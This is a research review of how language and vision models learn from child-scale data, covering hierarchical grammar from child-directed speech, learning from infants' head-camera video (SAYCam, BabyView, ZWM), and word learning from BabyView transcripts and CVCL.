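After 1 million words of pretraining, the models could already use two of the four grammatical features, but only the original RoBERTa often chose grammatical features over surface ones without help. It usually relied on grammar even when the presence of "the" predicted every training label. However, RoBERTa was the only model at its scale, and its pretraining text also came from more varied sources, so variety may explain part of the difference.

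The preference also depended on which surface feature competed with the grammar. Most models ignored sentence length even without clear examples, but they strongly favoured capitalisation, such as title case. "Surface bias" therefore averages over quite different cases.

A probe can therefore find a feature long before a model relies on it. Merullo and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance with a causality test, in which they changed the representation and checked whether the output changed accordingly. But they tested a model's recall of facts, not which of two features it would rely on when learning a new task.

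### Two rules for turning a statement into a question

Linguists have long used English questions to study which rules a learner prefers. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. This fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results when a clause comes between the subject and its verb.

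| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| Linear rule | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical rule | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Only the hierarchical rule gives a correct English question. In early experiments, standard sequence models trained from scratch on examples that fit both rules did not adopt the hierarchical one. In later work, some models pretrained on a large text corpus did adopt it.

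Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which kind of text produces this preference. They pretrained small T5-style models on different corpora, fine-tuned them on questions that fit both rules, and tested them on statements where the rules disagree. The table gives the share of the models' questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary.

| Pretraining text | Words | Correct auxiliary |
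|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and speech to children | 105 million | 60% |

Models trained on speech to children did better than models trained on twenty times as much Wikipedia text. Producing the hierarchical preference took about a billion words of standard Wikipedia but fewer of Simple Wikipedia, which has a smaller vocabulary and shorter sentences. Mueller and Linzen suggest that simple language repeats words in more contexts and contains more short, clearly structured sentences.

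All eight model designs scored higher after pretraining on 5 million words of CHILDES than on 10 million words of Wikipedia, by 16 to 55 points, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on one lucky run. But its size is uncertain. Mueller and Linzen chose the length of pretraining that gave the best results for CHILDES on these same tasks, then used it for Wikipedia too. They also pretrained each model only once, and the lower score with ten times as much Wikipedia text suggests that results may vary considerably between runs. Speech to children is also full of questions, which could help with this task. The same general pattern appeared when the models turned active sentences into passive ones, but most of those scores were too close to 100% to show large differences.

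Adding child-directed speech to a larger corpus did not help. Scores fell by 7 points in both cases, which is within the normal variation between fine-tuning runs. Mueller and Linzen suggest training on the simple text first and then on the larger corpus, but they did not test this. These results do not show whether child-directed speech is enough to learn a whole language, because the models were also trained on 100,000 constructed examples.

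### How the mix of sentences makes a rule unstable

Other researchers had attributed the hierarchical preference to longer training or to the objective of predicting the next word. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept both constant and varied the training sentences. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial version of English with a vocabulary of 72. The training examples of question formation fit both rules, and in most experiments the models also learned to copy statements. Only the copied statements could include centre embedding, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in the sentence about the unicorn that doesn't sing.

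Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 models in each group learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most models learned it, although none had seen such a sentence turned into a question. Qin and colleagues explain the difference by what the model has to predict. In a sentence like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", each verb closely follows its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict the verb. With centre embedding, the model has to keep track of a subject across the clause that separates it from its verb.

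The results became much less predictable when the copied statements were a mixture. All models scored 100% on new sentences that fit both rules, but on sentences where the rules conflict, accuracy in some runs kept rising and falling during training. Runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0%, depending on which rule the model had learned. Models trained on identical data could end up with opposite rules because they started from different random weights, so an average over such runs might not describe any individual model.

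Qin and colleagues found a separate effect of variety, measured by the number of different sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than 5 centre-embedded structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to those structures but not to new ones. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably applied the rule to all sentences.

However, more variety sometimes favoured the wrong rule. In another set of corpora, where 99% of the copied statements had no centre embedding, increasing the variety of the remaining 1% led the models to adopt the linear rule more consistently. Greater variety pushed the models towards a general rule, and the majority of the sentences determined which rule they adopted.

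These findings may be compatible with the advantage of simple text, even though centre embedding makes sentences more complex, because the two experiments measure complexity differently. Speech to children can have a small vocabulary and mostly short sentences and still contain some clauses that separate a subject from its verb. Wikipedia probably has more of these clauses, but they are spread over a far larger vocabulary, which may make the pattern harder to learn from a few million words. To test this, researchers would need to vary vocabulary and sentence structure separately. They would also need to pretrain each model several times, since Qin and colleagues found that a single run can learn either rule.

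## Learning to see from children's head-camera video

Small language models trained on a few million words of speech to children learned a grammatical preference that they did not learn from far more Wikipedia text. Vision models have shown no similar advantage from training on video of what children see. In Long and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on SAYCam scored 25 points lower on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet photographs. The footage itself may be less useful for training, or training methods that engineers developed for photographs may make poor use of it.

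### What the cameras recorded

SAYCam's families filmed for about two hours a week. The project encouraged them to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). The footage covers meals, play, reading and outdoor activities (*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*). BabyView's newer camera has a taller field of view, so the objects people talk about are more likely to be in the picture. BabyView has also grown quickly. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a release with about 2,700 hours from 51 children.

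A head camera films whatever is in front of the child, which may be a stretch of floor or a cup half hidden by a hand, whereas a photographer usually chooses a subject and centers it. SAYCam's frames measure only 640 by 480 pixels, and many are blurred or dark. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that blur, camera motion, hidden objects and the small number of places children visit may explain why current methods learn so little from this kind of video.

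The footage is also repetitive. The 194 hours from one SAYCam child, known as S, contain about 3.5 million frames at five frames per second, all from that child's surroundings.

Repetition may help, because a video can show the same cup from many angles. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which analysed 87 mealtimes filmed by infants' head cameras, proposes that repeated views of individual objects help infants generalise from few examples. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and parents playing with the same 24 toys. The children's views of the toys they attended to were more varied than the adults', and this variety helped image classifiers generalise, even to ordinary third-person pictures. Children's video may therefore contain varied views despite having little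 variety in places and objects.

### What general-purpose methods learned

In 2020, Orhan and colleagues introduced a temporal method that learns by identifying which segment of video a frame came from. It learned more from SAYCam than two contrastive methods did. On 26 categories of things in child S's surroundings, its representations performed nearly as well as those of an ImageNet-trained network, and sometimes better. Models trained on video from the other two children could also recognise the categories in S's frames.

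That test favoured models trained on children's video. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used nine tasks, only one of which came from SAYCam. They trained the same network with DINO on several datasets and divided each score by the score of the network trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Average relative score |
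|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| Kinetics, short YouTube clips of actions (200 hours) | 74.5 |
| All three SAYCam children (472 hours) | 70.2 |
| Child S (194 hours) | 69.7 |
| A random 10% of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A (141 hours) | 66.5 |
| Ego4D, video from adults' head cameras (200 hours) | 65.6 |
| Child Y (137 hours) | 64.5 |
| No training | 18.6 |

Pretraining on Child S's 3.5 million frames therefore worked about as well as pretraining on 128,000 ImageNet photographs. The standard errors across tasks are 6 to 8 points, so the ranking of the video corpora means little. Adults' video did about as well as children's, which suggests that the child's viewpoint made little difference to these averages.

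The models trained on children's video were worse at separating objects from their backgrounds. One test fitted a probe on images of 50 objects against some backgrounds, then tested it on the same objects against other backgrounds. These models did worse on it than the ImageNet model. Models trained on small parts of ImageNet also focused less on objects. Orhan and Lake suggest that a model must see objects against many different backgrounds before it can ignore the background, and a child's home has few.

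Learning from motion improved object recognition. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two masked autoencoders with the same architecture on child S's video, one on clips and the other on single frames. The clips were 16 frames long and covered about four seconds, with 90% of the patches hidden. After fine-tuning on 2% of ImageNet's labelled images, the video model scored 69% and the image model 57%. The video model also led by 9 points on drawings and 12 points on images with altered textures, so it may rely more on shape. The two models hid different proportions of each frame, which could account for part of the gap.

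The model trained on child S's head-camera video recognised actions as well as one trained on 200 hours of Kinetics. A model trained on all 1,330 hours of Kinetics did better than both.

### From 194 hours to several years

Child S's footage amounts to about 16 days of waking experience. To estimate what more video would do, Orhan and colleagues trained further models on 0.194, 1.94 and 19.4 hours of it. (They describe the range as four orders of magnitude, but it is a thousandfold, or three.) They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the amount of video:

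accuracy = a + b log₁₀(hours).

On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in video adds a fixed number of points. Extending the line to 100 times the full 194 hours of video gave a predicted gain of over 30 points on one action test and about 20 on another, both after fine-tuning on 50 labelled clips per action.

The prediction assumes that b stays the same far beyond the measured range, although accuracy can't exceed 100% and gains usually shrink before then. It also assumes that later hours of video would be as informative as earlier ones. They might contain more new material if the child starts nursery, or less if the child spends another year in the same rooms. The prediction also keeps the model's size and image resolution fixed, and its slope is estimated from only four amounts of video.

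In the same study, adding the other two children's video made the corpus 2.4 times as large. At the fitted rate, this should have raised accuracy on the first action test by about 6 points, but it gave no improvement. Orhan and colleagues suspect that dark, low-quality clips from these two children were responsible. If so, the number of hours alone is a poor predictor of accuracy.

Fixing the model's size can change the forecast enormously. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, varied the amount of video n, the number of parameters d and the number of pixels r together. He fitted 78 models with

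accuracy = (α_n log n + β_n)(α_d log d + β_d)(α_r log r + β_r),

where the α and β terms are constants. Because the three factors multiply, a larger model or a sharper image makes each additional hour of video more valuable. With a small model and low resolution, the fit implied that matching human accuracy on ImageNet would take between 1 million and 100 million years of video. With 2.5 billion parameters and images of 952 by 952 pixels, it implied 2.3 years.

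The shorter estimate depends heavily on the formula. The largest model actually trained, on about 5,000 hours of video, had the correct category among its top five guesses 71.4% of the time. The formula predicts 93.6% after quadrupling all three quantities, and one more doubling would take the prediction past 100%. The prediction exceeds the human benchmark of 90% only with fine-tuning on 2% of ImageNet's labels. With about 1%, the number of labelled images people saw in the original experiment, it is 83.5%. Children's video made up only a tenth of the corpus. Most of the rest came from adults' head cameras, and 13% was feature films.

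### Predicting a frame from a few patches

Aw and colleagues changed the training objective instead of adding data. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) is a masked autoencoder that works on pairs of frames from the same video, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame consists of 1,024 small patches. The model receives the whole first frame f₁ and a random 10% of the patches of the second frame f₂, and it predicts the complete second frame. Training minimises the average of

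‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²,

where f̂₂ is the prediction and the expression adds up the squared errors over the pixels.

Suppose a hand slides a red cup to the right. About a hundred patches of the second frame are visible, too few to show what the cup looks like, so the model has to take its appearance from the first frame. But even one red patch in a new position shows how far the cup has moved. The visible patches therefore come to carry information about motion. In a test on 100 Kinetics clips, revealing 1% of the second frame's patches reduced the error on other patches by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%.

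Aw and colleagues extract information from the model without training a probe. They make a small change to the input, run the model with and without the change, and compare the two predictions.

| What they extract | Change to the input | How they get the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of a point | Add a white dot at that point in the first frame | Find where the dot changes the predicted second frame |
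| Depth | Add the dot to the left image of a stereo pair, with the right image as the second frame | Measure how far the dot shifts, since nearer points shift further |
| Outline of an object | Move one patch of the object in the second frame | Mark the pixels that the model moves along with it |
| Effect of a hand's movement | Reveal the hand's new position | Check whether the prediction is closer to the real second frame than to the first |

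For example, if a dot added at pixel (100, 80) appears at (112, 80) in the prediction, that part of the cup has moved 12 pixels to the right. For the last two readouts, the researchers also show the model some unchanged patches at the corners or borders of the second frame, to indicate that the camera is still.

Aw and colleagues call these readouts "zero-shot" because the model never sees a labelled example of the task. People still built some knowledge into the readouts, such as the fact that nearby points shift more between the two eyes' views. The researchers compare the readouts to instructions and suggest that evolution may have built similar routines into the brain.

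### The same models on different video

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on 868 hours of BabyView, about 670 hours of Kinetics, and a mixture of about 7,000 hours from the internet and computer-vision datasets. They also trained DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 from scratch on BabyView and compared them with the versions their developers released. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 have no perturbation readout, so the researchers matched patches by the similarity of their vectors.

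The motion column gives the share of points located correctly, averaged over five error limits from 1 to 16 pixels. The depth column gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picks the more distant point, so guessing would score about 50%. The outlines column gives the overlap between the model's outline and the true one, and the last column gives accuracy on the effects of a hand's movement.

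| Model | Training data | Motion | Depth | Outlines | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, 170 million parameters | Mixed video | 71.3 | 98.1 | 52.2 | 98 |
| ZWM, 170 million | BabyView | 61.6 | 94.2 | 49.6 | 94 |
| ZWM, 1 billion | Mixed video | 74.0 | 96.1 | 61.0 | 100 |
| ZWM, 1 billion | BabyView | 65.0 | 89.3 | 50.0 | 95 |
| DINOv3 | Web images | 37.5 | 63.1 | 48.4 | – |
| DINOv3 | BabyView | 34.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 | – |
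| V-JEPA 2 | Developers' corpus | 29.3 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 96 |
| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView | 21.5 | 68.0 | 37.3 | 37 |
| Best model trained with labels | Varies | 62.5 | 100 | 62.2 | – |

Without any labels, ZWM trained on children's video was about as good at tracking points as the best supervised model that also saw only two frames. It was close behind on depth but well behind on outlines. (Small differences in depth mean little, because the test has only 103 pairs.)

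The mixed video gave better results than BabyView in every column, and the larger model gained more from it. On outlines, going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters added almost 9 points with mixed video but less than half a point with BabyView. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that larger models trained on ImageNet did no better than smaller ones. Unlike their comparison, this one held the number of examples fixed at about 102 million pairs of frames, so shorter training can't explain the result. But the mixed corpus differs from BabyView in amount, variety and content, and any of these could explain its advantage.

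Kinetics is smaller than BabyView but far more varied, so the model trained on it helps separate the effects of the amount and variety of data. Aw and colleagues report that ZWM trained on BabyView achieved most of the performance of the models trained on Kinetics and on mixed video.

The researchers then restricted the corpus to 132 hours from one child, aged 9 to 30 months. They trained a model on this video for the usual number of steps, which amounted to roughly seven times as many frame pairs as the video has frames. It performed about as well as the full BabyView model on most tasks. As a control, the researchers trained another model on 132 hours sampled at random across all 34 children, which show many more homes. Since one child's video nearly matched the full corpus, more homes can't have added much on most of these tasks.

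Other models were trained on the single child's video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. These models also performed about as well, even though training in order can make a network forget what it learned earlier. One home was enough for tasks that depend on motion, perhaps because an object such as a cup moves in much the same way in every kitchen.

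### The objective and the readout

ZWM differs from DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 in both its objective and its readout, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Aw and colleagues therefore varied the objective and readout separately, using the smaller model and BabyView throughout. In each cell of the table, the first score comes from matching similar patches and the second from perturbing the input.

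| Patches hidden during training | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the first frame, 90% in the second (ZWM) | 52.6 / 61.6 | 87.2 / 94.2 | 41.7 / 49.6 |
| 90% in both frames | 34.4 / 54.2 | 69.5 / 71.8 | 37.9 / 47.9 |
| 45% in both frames | 12.7 / 48.2 | 54.3 / 73.8 | 16.3 / 21.3 |

The last model sees as many patches in total as ZWM, spread equally over the two frames, but does far worse. Predicting one frame from another seems to force a model to learn which points in the two frames correspond, and equal masking lets it rely more on patches within the same frame. The objective mattered most for depth. For outlines, hiding 90% of both frames lowered the score by less than 2 points with the perturbation readout, while going back to matching patches lowered ZWM's score by 8 points.

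The choice of readout can even reverse the ranking of two corpora. With perturbation, the smaller ZWM did better on motion, depth and outlines when trained on mixed video than when trained on BabyView. With patch matching, the BabyView version did better on all three, for example by 52.6 to 45.5 on motion. A low score for a model trained on children's video may therefore reflect the testing method as much as what the model learned.

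### Predicting activity in the brain

Aw and colleagues also tested how well the models' activations predict the brain's responses to images. They fitted a linear regression from the activations to fMRI scans of people and to recordings from neurons in macaques, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new images. They corrected the correlation for noise in the brain data, so the highest score a model should reach is 1. The table gives averages over higher visual areas, which are more involved in recognising objects.

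| Model | Usual corpus | BabyView | Loss from children's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 300 million parameters | 1.07 | 0.96 | 10.4% |
| ZWM, 170 million | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2.1% |
| ZWM, 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.5% |

The change of corpus affected ZWM much less than V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2's loss grew from 3.4% in the first human visual area to 16.2% in the highest areas tested, while ZWM's stayed below 5% in every area.

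But V-JEPA 2's larger drop is partly due to its higher starting score. After training on BabyView, it scored almost the same as the smaller ZWM, and the version trained on its usual corpus was still the best predictor of higher areas. The two drops also follow different changes in data, because V-JEPA 2's usual corpus is far larger than ZWM's 7,000 hours. Aw and colleagues also caution that errors in estimating the noise strongly affect scores above 1.

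### Whether the objective was the bottleneck

Aw and colleagues conclude that the right built-in structure can greatly reduce the data a model needs. Their depth results support this. Switching the smaller ZWM from BabyView to eight times as much mixed video raised its depth score by 4 points, whereas hiding 90% of both frames instead of only the second lowered it by 22. On motion, changing the video made a larger difference (10 points) than changing the mask (7 points). The billion-parameter model also gained 11 points on outlines from mixed video. Both the objective and the data therefore limited performance on motion and outlines.

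When tested with patch matching on depth and outlines, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 did better after training on BabyView than after training on their usual corpora in three of four comparisons, and no worse in the fourth. Training on children's video therefore doesn't explain why they scored below ZWM on these two tasks, so ZWM's higher scores don't show that it overcame a shortage of data.

The largest gap between models trained on children's video and those trained on web images has been in recognising categories. V-JEPA 2 reached 53.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe after training on BabyView, close to the 52.5% that Long and colleagues obtained with SAYCam. Aw and colleagues test motion, depth, outlines and short physical interactions. A model can follow a cup across a table without representing it as the same kind of thing as a mug, and they acknowledge that ZWM leaves open how children learn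 to group things into named categories.

Evidence on recognition is mixed. Orhan and colleagues trained a video model and an image model on recordings from child S, and the video model did better, which shows that the objective matters for recognition too. But more children's video was not enough to replace web data when Frank and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ZWM, trained DINOv3 from scratch on the 2,700-hour release of BabyView. The model could sort photographs of isolated objects almost perfectly, but it was much less useful than the web-trained version for learning words from cluttered everyday scenes, even when the test images also came from head cameras. Training a ZWM on the same release and testing it on the same task would show whether its objective helps with categories as well as motion.

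## Learning language from child-scale input

Children hear between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while modern large language models often train on 1 to 10 trillion, according to Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) in *Baby Scale*. That is 10,000 to 1 million times as many words. But children can often see what the words refer to, and a text corpus doesn't provide that information.

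Much of the research on training with small amounts of text comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on 10 million or 100 million words from a mix of speech to children and other sources. Because the text is fixed, the competition rewards better architectures and training methods but can't show which text is best to learn from. Feng and colleagues instead kept the models fixed and varied the text.

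The researchers used BabyView transcripts from 20 English-speaking families. One family's transcripts contained about 1,000 tokens and another's contained 725,000. All 20 families' transcripts together contained 2.8 million, well below what a single child hears. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT, a model that did well in the BabyLM Challenge and learns by predicting both next words and hidden words. They trained each model five times on each dataset, from different random starting points.

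### Grammar, meaning and world knowledge

The results below are for the larger GPT-2, and the grammar scores come from Zorro. The word similarity test correlates the model's judgements of how alike two words are with people's judgements. The inherited properties test checks whether the model infers, for example, that an invented animal described as a kind of dog can bark. The world knowledge test requires the model to pick the more plausible of two continuations. Guessing gives 50% on every test except word similarity, where it gives a correlation of about 0.

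| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity | Inherited properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2 | 0.05 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1 | 0.04 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6 | 0.04 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| All text from the 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1 | 0.15 | 50.5 | 50.1 |

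The models' grammar improved well before their other abilities, and their world knowledge did not improve at all. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models learn most syntax from about 10 million words but need billions of words to learn common sense.

Training this model on text from 20 homes instead of the same amount from one did not help, but training it on all the text, almost four times as much, added 10 points on grammar. In the other three models, mixing homes added 1 or 2 points, and using all the text added another 4 to 7. At this scale, the amount of speech seems to matter more than the number of families it comes from.

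Feng and colleagues also trained models on between 10 million and 200 million words of TinyDialogues, a set of GPT-4-written conversations between children and adults. Scores on all four tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and in most cases the slope differed significantly from BabyView's. The researchers suggest that the synthetic conversations may be richer and more varied than real ones. However, the smallest TinyDialogues set is more than three times as large as all the BabyView text, so world knowledge might start to improve only after about 10 million words, whatever their source.

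### Differences between families

Ten families contributed more than 100,000 tokens each. The larger GPT-2's grammar scores ranged from 55.6% to 59.5% across these families, but scores also varied between training runs on the same family's speech, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.6 points. This model's results are therefore weak evidence that some families' speech is better training text.

The pattern across models is more convincing. All four models scored lower on grammar when trained on the second-largest family's transcripts (570,000 tokens) than when trained on those of two families with less than half as much text. Something about the speech other than its quantity may be responsible.

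But even a score of 60% may not reflect much learning. For both sizes of GPT-BERT, the best single-family grammar score came from a family with only 3,457 tokens, which is hardly enough to learn English grammar from. A barely trained model may prefer some words to others, and those preferences may happen to favour the correct sentences in some of Zorro's tests.

To find out what makes a family's speech useful, Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of each dataset. The best predictors of test scores included how strongly neighbouring words go together, how varied the sequences of word types are, and the number of words the child and caregivers said, which largely reflects the dataset's size. With 175 features and only 25 datasets, a regression can easily fit patterns that don't hold in other datasets. In 8 of the 12 combinations of model and test, their linear regression predicted scores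 for held-out datasets less accurately than the average score would have.

The researchers also tested whether the models could predict the order in which children learn words. They estimated the age at which half of children say each word from vocabulary checklists that parents in BabyView regularly fill in. The paper's abstract reports that the models' word probabilities correlate with children's learning. But in regressions that also included each word's concreteness and word class, these probabilities never fitted the ages better than word frequency did.

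### Speech to children as training text

Mueller and Linzen found that training small models on speech to children gave them a preference for hierarchical grammar. A 2024 study by Feng, Goodman and Frank had less favourable results. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the study suggested that speech to children alone might be less informative than the BabyLM mixture, but did not establish why.

*EgoBabyVLM* offers a clearer comparison because it trained the same BERT model on 1.12 million words from each of four sources. It removed the children's own speech from the BabyView transcripts and took its captions from COCO, a standard set of photographs with human-written descriptions.

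| Text | Grammar (Zorro) | Word meaning | Visual properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView speech | 76.3 | 79.1 | 64.5 |
| Speech from adults' head cameras (Ego4D) | 75.6 | 82.3 | 65.1 |
| Speech in instructional videos | 72.3 | 86.4 | 72.5 |
| Photograph captions | 62.3 | 88.4 | 74.4 |

Speech around children was the best source for grammar and the worst for the other two tests, so its value as training text depends on what the model is supposed to learn. The visual test checks, for example, whether a model rates "the banana is yellow" as more probable than "the television is yellow", and captions often mention colours and shapes. Only the grammar scores are strictly comparable across corpora, because the other tests take their words from each corpus.

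The choice of model mattered even more. After training on the BabyView speech, GPT-2 scored only 59.7% on grammar, almost 17 points below BERT. Part of this gap may come from BERT's longer training, which allowed up to 300 passes through the text, compared with 30 for GPT-2.

### Words paired with a child's view

CVCL is a well-known attempt to learn words from a child's experience. Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained it on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child and transcripts of the parents' speech. The training works like CLIP's, with video frames in place of web images and the words spoken at that moment in place of captions. The model learned to connect some words with the right objects.

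How well CVCL matches words to pictures depends on the test. On DevBench, a set of tests adapted from child psychology, it picked the right picture for a word 59.2% of the time from two pictures (chance is 50%) and 27.7% from four (chance is 25%), according to *EgoBabyVLM*. Yet Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025) report in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* that CVCL recognises everyday objects well in clear pictures on a white background. They took their 67 kinds of object from the original CVCL study, whereas DevBench may include words the child's parents rarely or never used.

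Batsell and colleagues tested whether such models also learn the properties of objects. They used an image generator to make pictures of each object in nine colours, three sizes and two textures. In the test without words, they separately averaged the vectors of all the green cups, all the red cups and so on, and checked whether the vector of a new picture of a cup was closest to the right average.

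| Property | Models trained on SAYCam | Models trained on ImageNet or web images |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Better | Worse |
| Colour | Worse | Better |
| Texture | Similar | Similar |

A DINO model trained on SAYCam without any words had as much trouble with colour as CVCL, so the language training is probably not the cause. DINO did much better on colour after training on ImageNet, which suggests that the problem comes from the SAYCam video. The dark, low-quality footage is one possible explanation, though the experiment doesn't test this.

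"Size" in this test means how much of the picture an object fills, from less than 20% to more than 70%. A cup fills more of a head camera's view when a child picks it up, so the video may show the same object at many apparent sizes. The models' advantage on this test isn't evidence that they represent real-world size, such as a bus being bigger than a cup.

The results with words were worse. When Batsell and colleagues compared pictures with phrases such as "red cup", CLIP and a similar web-trained model, SigLIP, identified colours almost perfectly, while CVCL was at chance for every colour. The parents in SAYCam often used common colour words such as "red" and "blue", but a model can't easily connect these words to colours that its visual representation barely separates. On size, CVCL scored 41.3% with "huge" and 17.0% with "big", where chance was 25%, so it hadn't learned a stable meaning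 for either word.

### Measuring whether words match the picture

CVCL is trained as if speech describes what the camera shows, but parents often talk about something else. A parent might say "let's find your shoes" while the camera points at the ceiling. *EgoBabyVLM* introduces a score for how well speech and pictures match across a whole corpus.

To compute the score, the researchers use CLIP to turn every frame and utterance into vectors and measure the cosine similarity of each true pair. They then reassign the utterances to frames at random and measure the similarities again. If P is the distribution of similarities for the true pairs and Q the distribution for the shuffled ones, the alignment score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them,

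A = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

The score is 0 if true and shuffled pairs have the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The researchers also calculated it with Perception Encoder, a newer model that can process video clips.

| Corpus | Score with CLIP | Score with Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 0.043 |
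| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 0.418 |
| Captioned images | 0.916 | 0.969 |

Very different sets of utterances can produce the same score. Suppose that similarity could only be high or low. A score of 0.012 would result if 56.5% of true pairs and 43.5% of shuffled pairs had high similarity, but also if 2.4% of true pairs and no shuffled pairs did. In the first case, nearly every utterance is a poor guide to the picture. In the second, most utterances are useless, but a child might learn a lot from the few that match perfectly.

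The score also depends on what a web-trained model can recognise. If CLIP doesn't notice a half-hidden cup in a blurred frame, a parent's remark about the cup counts as a mismatch. The researchers made several checks:

- They shuffled 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the captions in the image corpus, and the score fell steadily.
- They repeated the measurement with Perception Encoder, which gave BabyView a score five times as high and ranked it above Ego4D. Both still scored far below instructional videos.
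- They compared the score with three other methods, one of which measures how closely the speech resembles captions that a model wrote for the video.

The large gaps support the conclusion that children's video is much less aligned than instructional video. But the shuffling check used clear images, so it doesn't show that the score works on head-camera footage. All these methods also depend on models trained on other kinds of data. Having people rate a sample of BabyView pairs would be a more independent check.

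The score for captioned images is probably inflated too. To make this corpus as large as the others, the researchers added about 500,000 web images to COCO's roughly 110,000 photographs. They used Perception Encoder to find images similar to each caption and another model to choose the best matches. The close alignment therefore resulted partly from how they built the corpus.

### Training on the four corpora

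The researchers then trained two kinds of model on similar amounts of data from each corpus: about 4 million images, 1.12 million words and 400,000 to 480,000 image-text pairs. CLIP+ learns to match pictures with words while its image and text networks also continue training separately. LLaVA learns to generate the words that go with a picture. The researchers tested the models on Machine-DevBench, which uses only words that appear in all four corpora. For each word or sentence, the model chooses the matching picture from two generated ones, such as a dog and a cat.

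| Training data | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Ego4D | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned images | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Captioned images, 25% shuffled | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Captioned images, 50% shuffled | 64.6 | 55.3 |
| Captioned images, 75% shuffled | 61.2 | 50.9 |
| Captioned images, 100% shuffled | 48.8 | 49.4 |

The models trained on head-camera video learned very little, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. An off-the-shelf CLIP model scored 78.8%. Shuffling the captions lowered accuracy even though the images and words stayed the same, which shows that the alignment between images and captions matters.

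But CLIP+ still scored 5 points higher with three-quarters of the captions wrong than it did with instructional videos. The formula gives that shuffled corpus an alignment score of at most about 0.14, below the 0.193 for instructional videos. Something other than alignment must explain the difference, perhaps clearer images or a closer resemblance to the test pictures.

BabyView's images also provided a weaker starting point. Before any training with words, the vision network trained on BabyView scored 52.9% on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 71.9% for one trained on the caption corpus. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the BabyView network had still learned a good deal about objects. But the CLIP+ model built on it chose the right picture for a noun only 52.0% of the time, so it failed to connect most of that knowledge to words. Training with words also lowered the network's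 ImageNet score to 47.5%, although psychologists have suggested that hearing names helps children form visual categories.

### Missing signal or missed signal

*EgoBabyVLM* argues that, since infants learn from similar input, current methods fail to use the signals in everyday experience. That argument depends on the recordings preserving what infants use, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice, and the video doesn't directly record where the child or parent is looking. The models also trained on 1.12 million words, at most about a ninth of what a child hears.

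The models may have missed some signals in the recordings. Each training pair combines an utterance with a frame from the same moment, so "that was a big dog" won't help if the dog has just left the frame. The researchers acknowledge that this could make alignment look weaker than it is. They suggest models that follow references over longer periods and use cues such as pointing and gaze.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *BabyVLM-V2* by replacing the speech with accurate descriptions. They first used web-trained models to remove SAYCam clips whose speech didn't match the video, which left 138 of 478 hours. They then trained one LLaVA-style model from scratch on the remaining speech and another on captions that GPT-4o wrote for the same video. On a test of choosing which of four pictures matched a word, the speech-trained model scored 32.4% and the caption-trained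 model 34.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Both models had trained on thousands of examples of this task.

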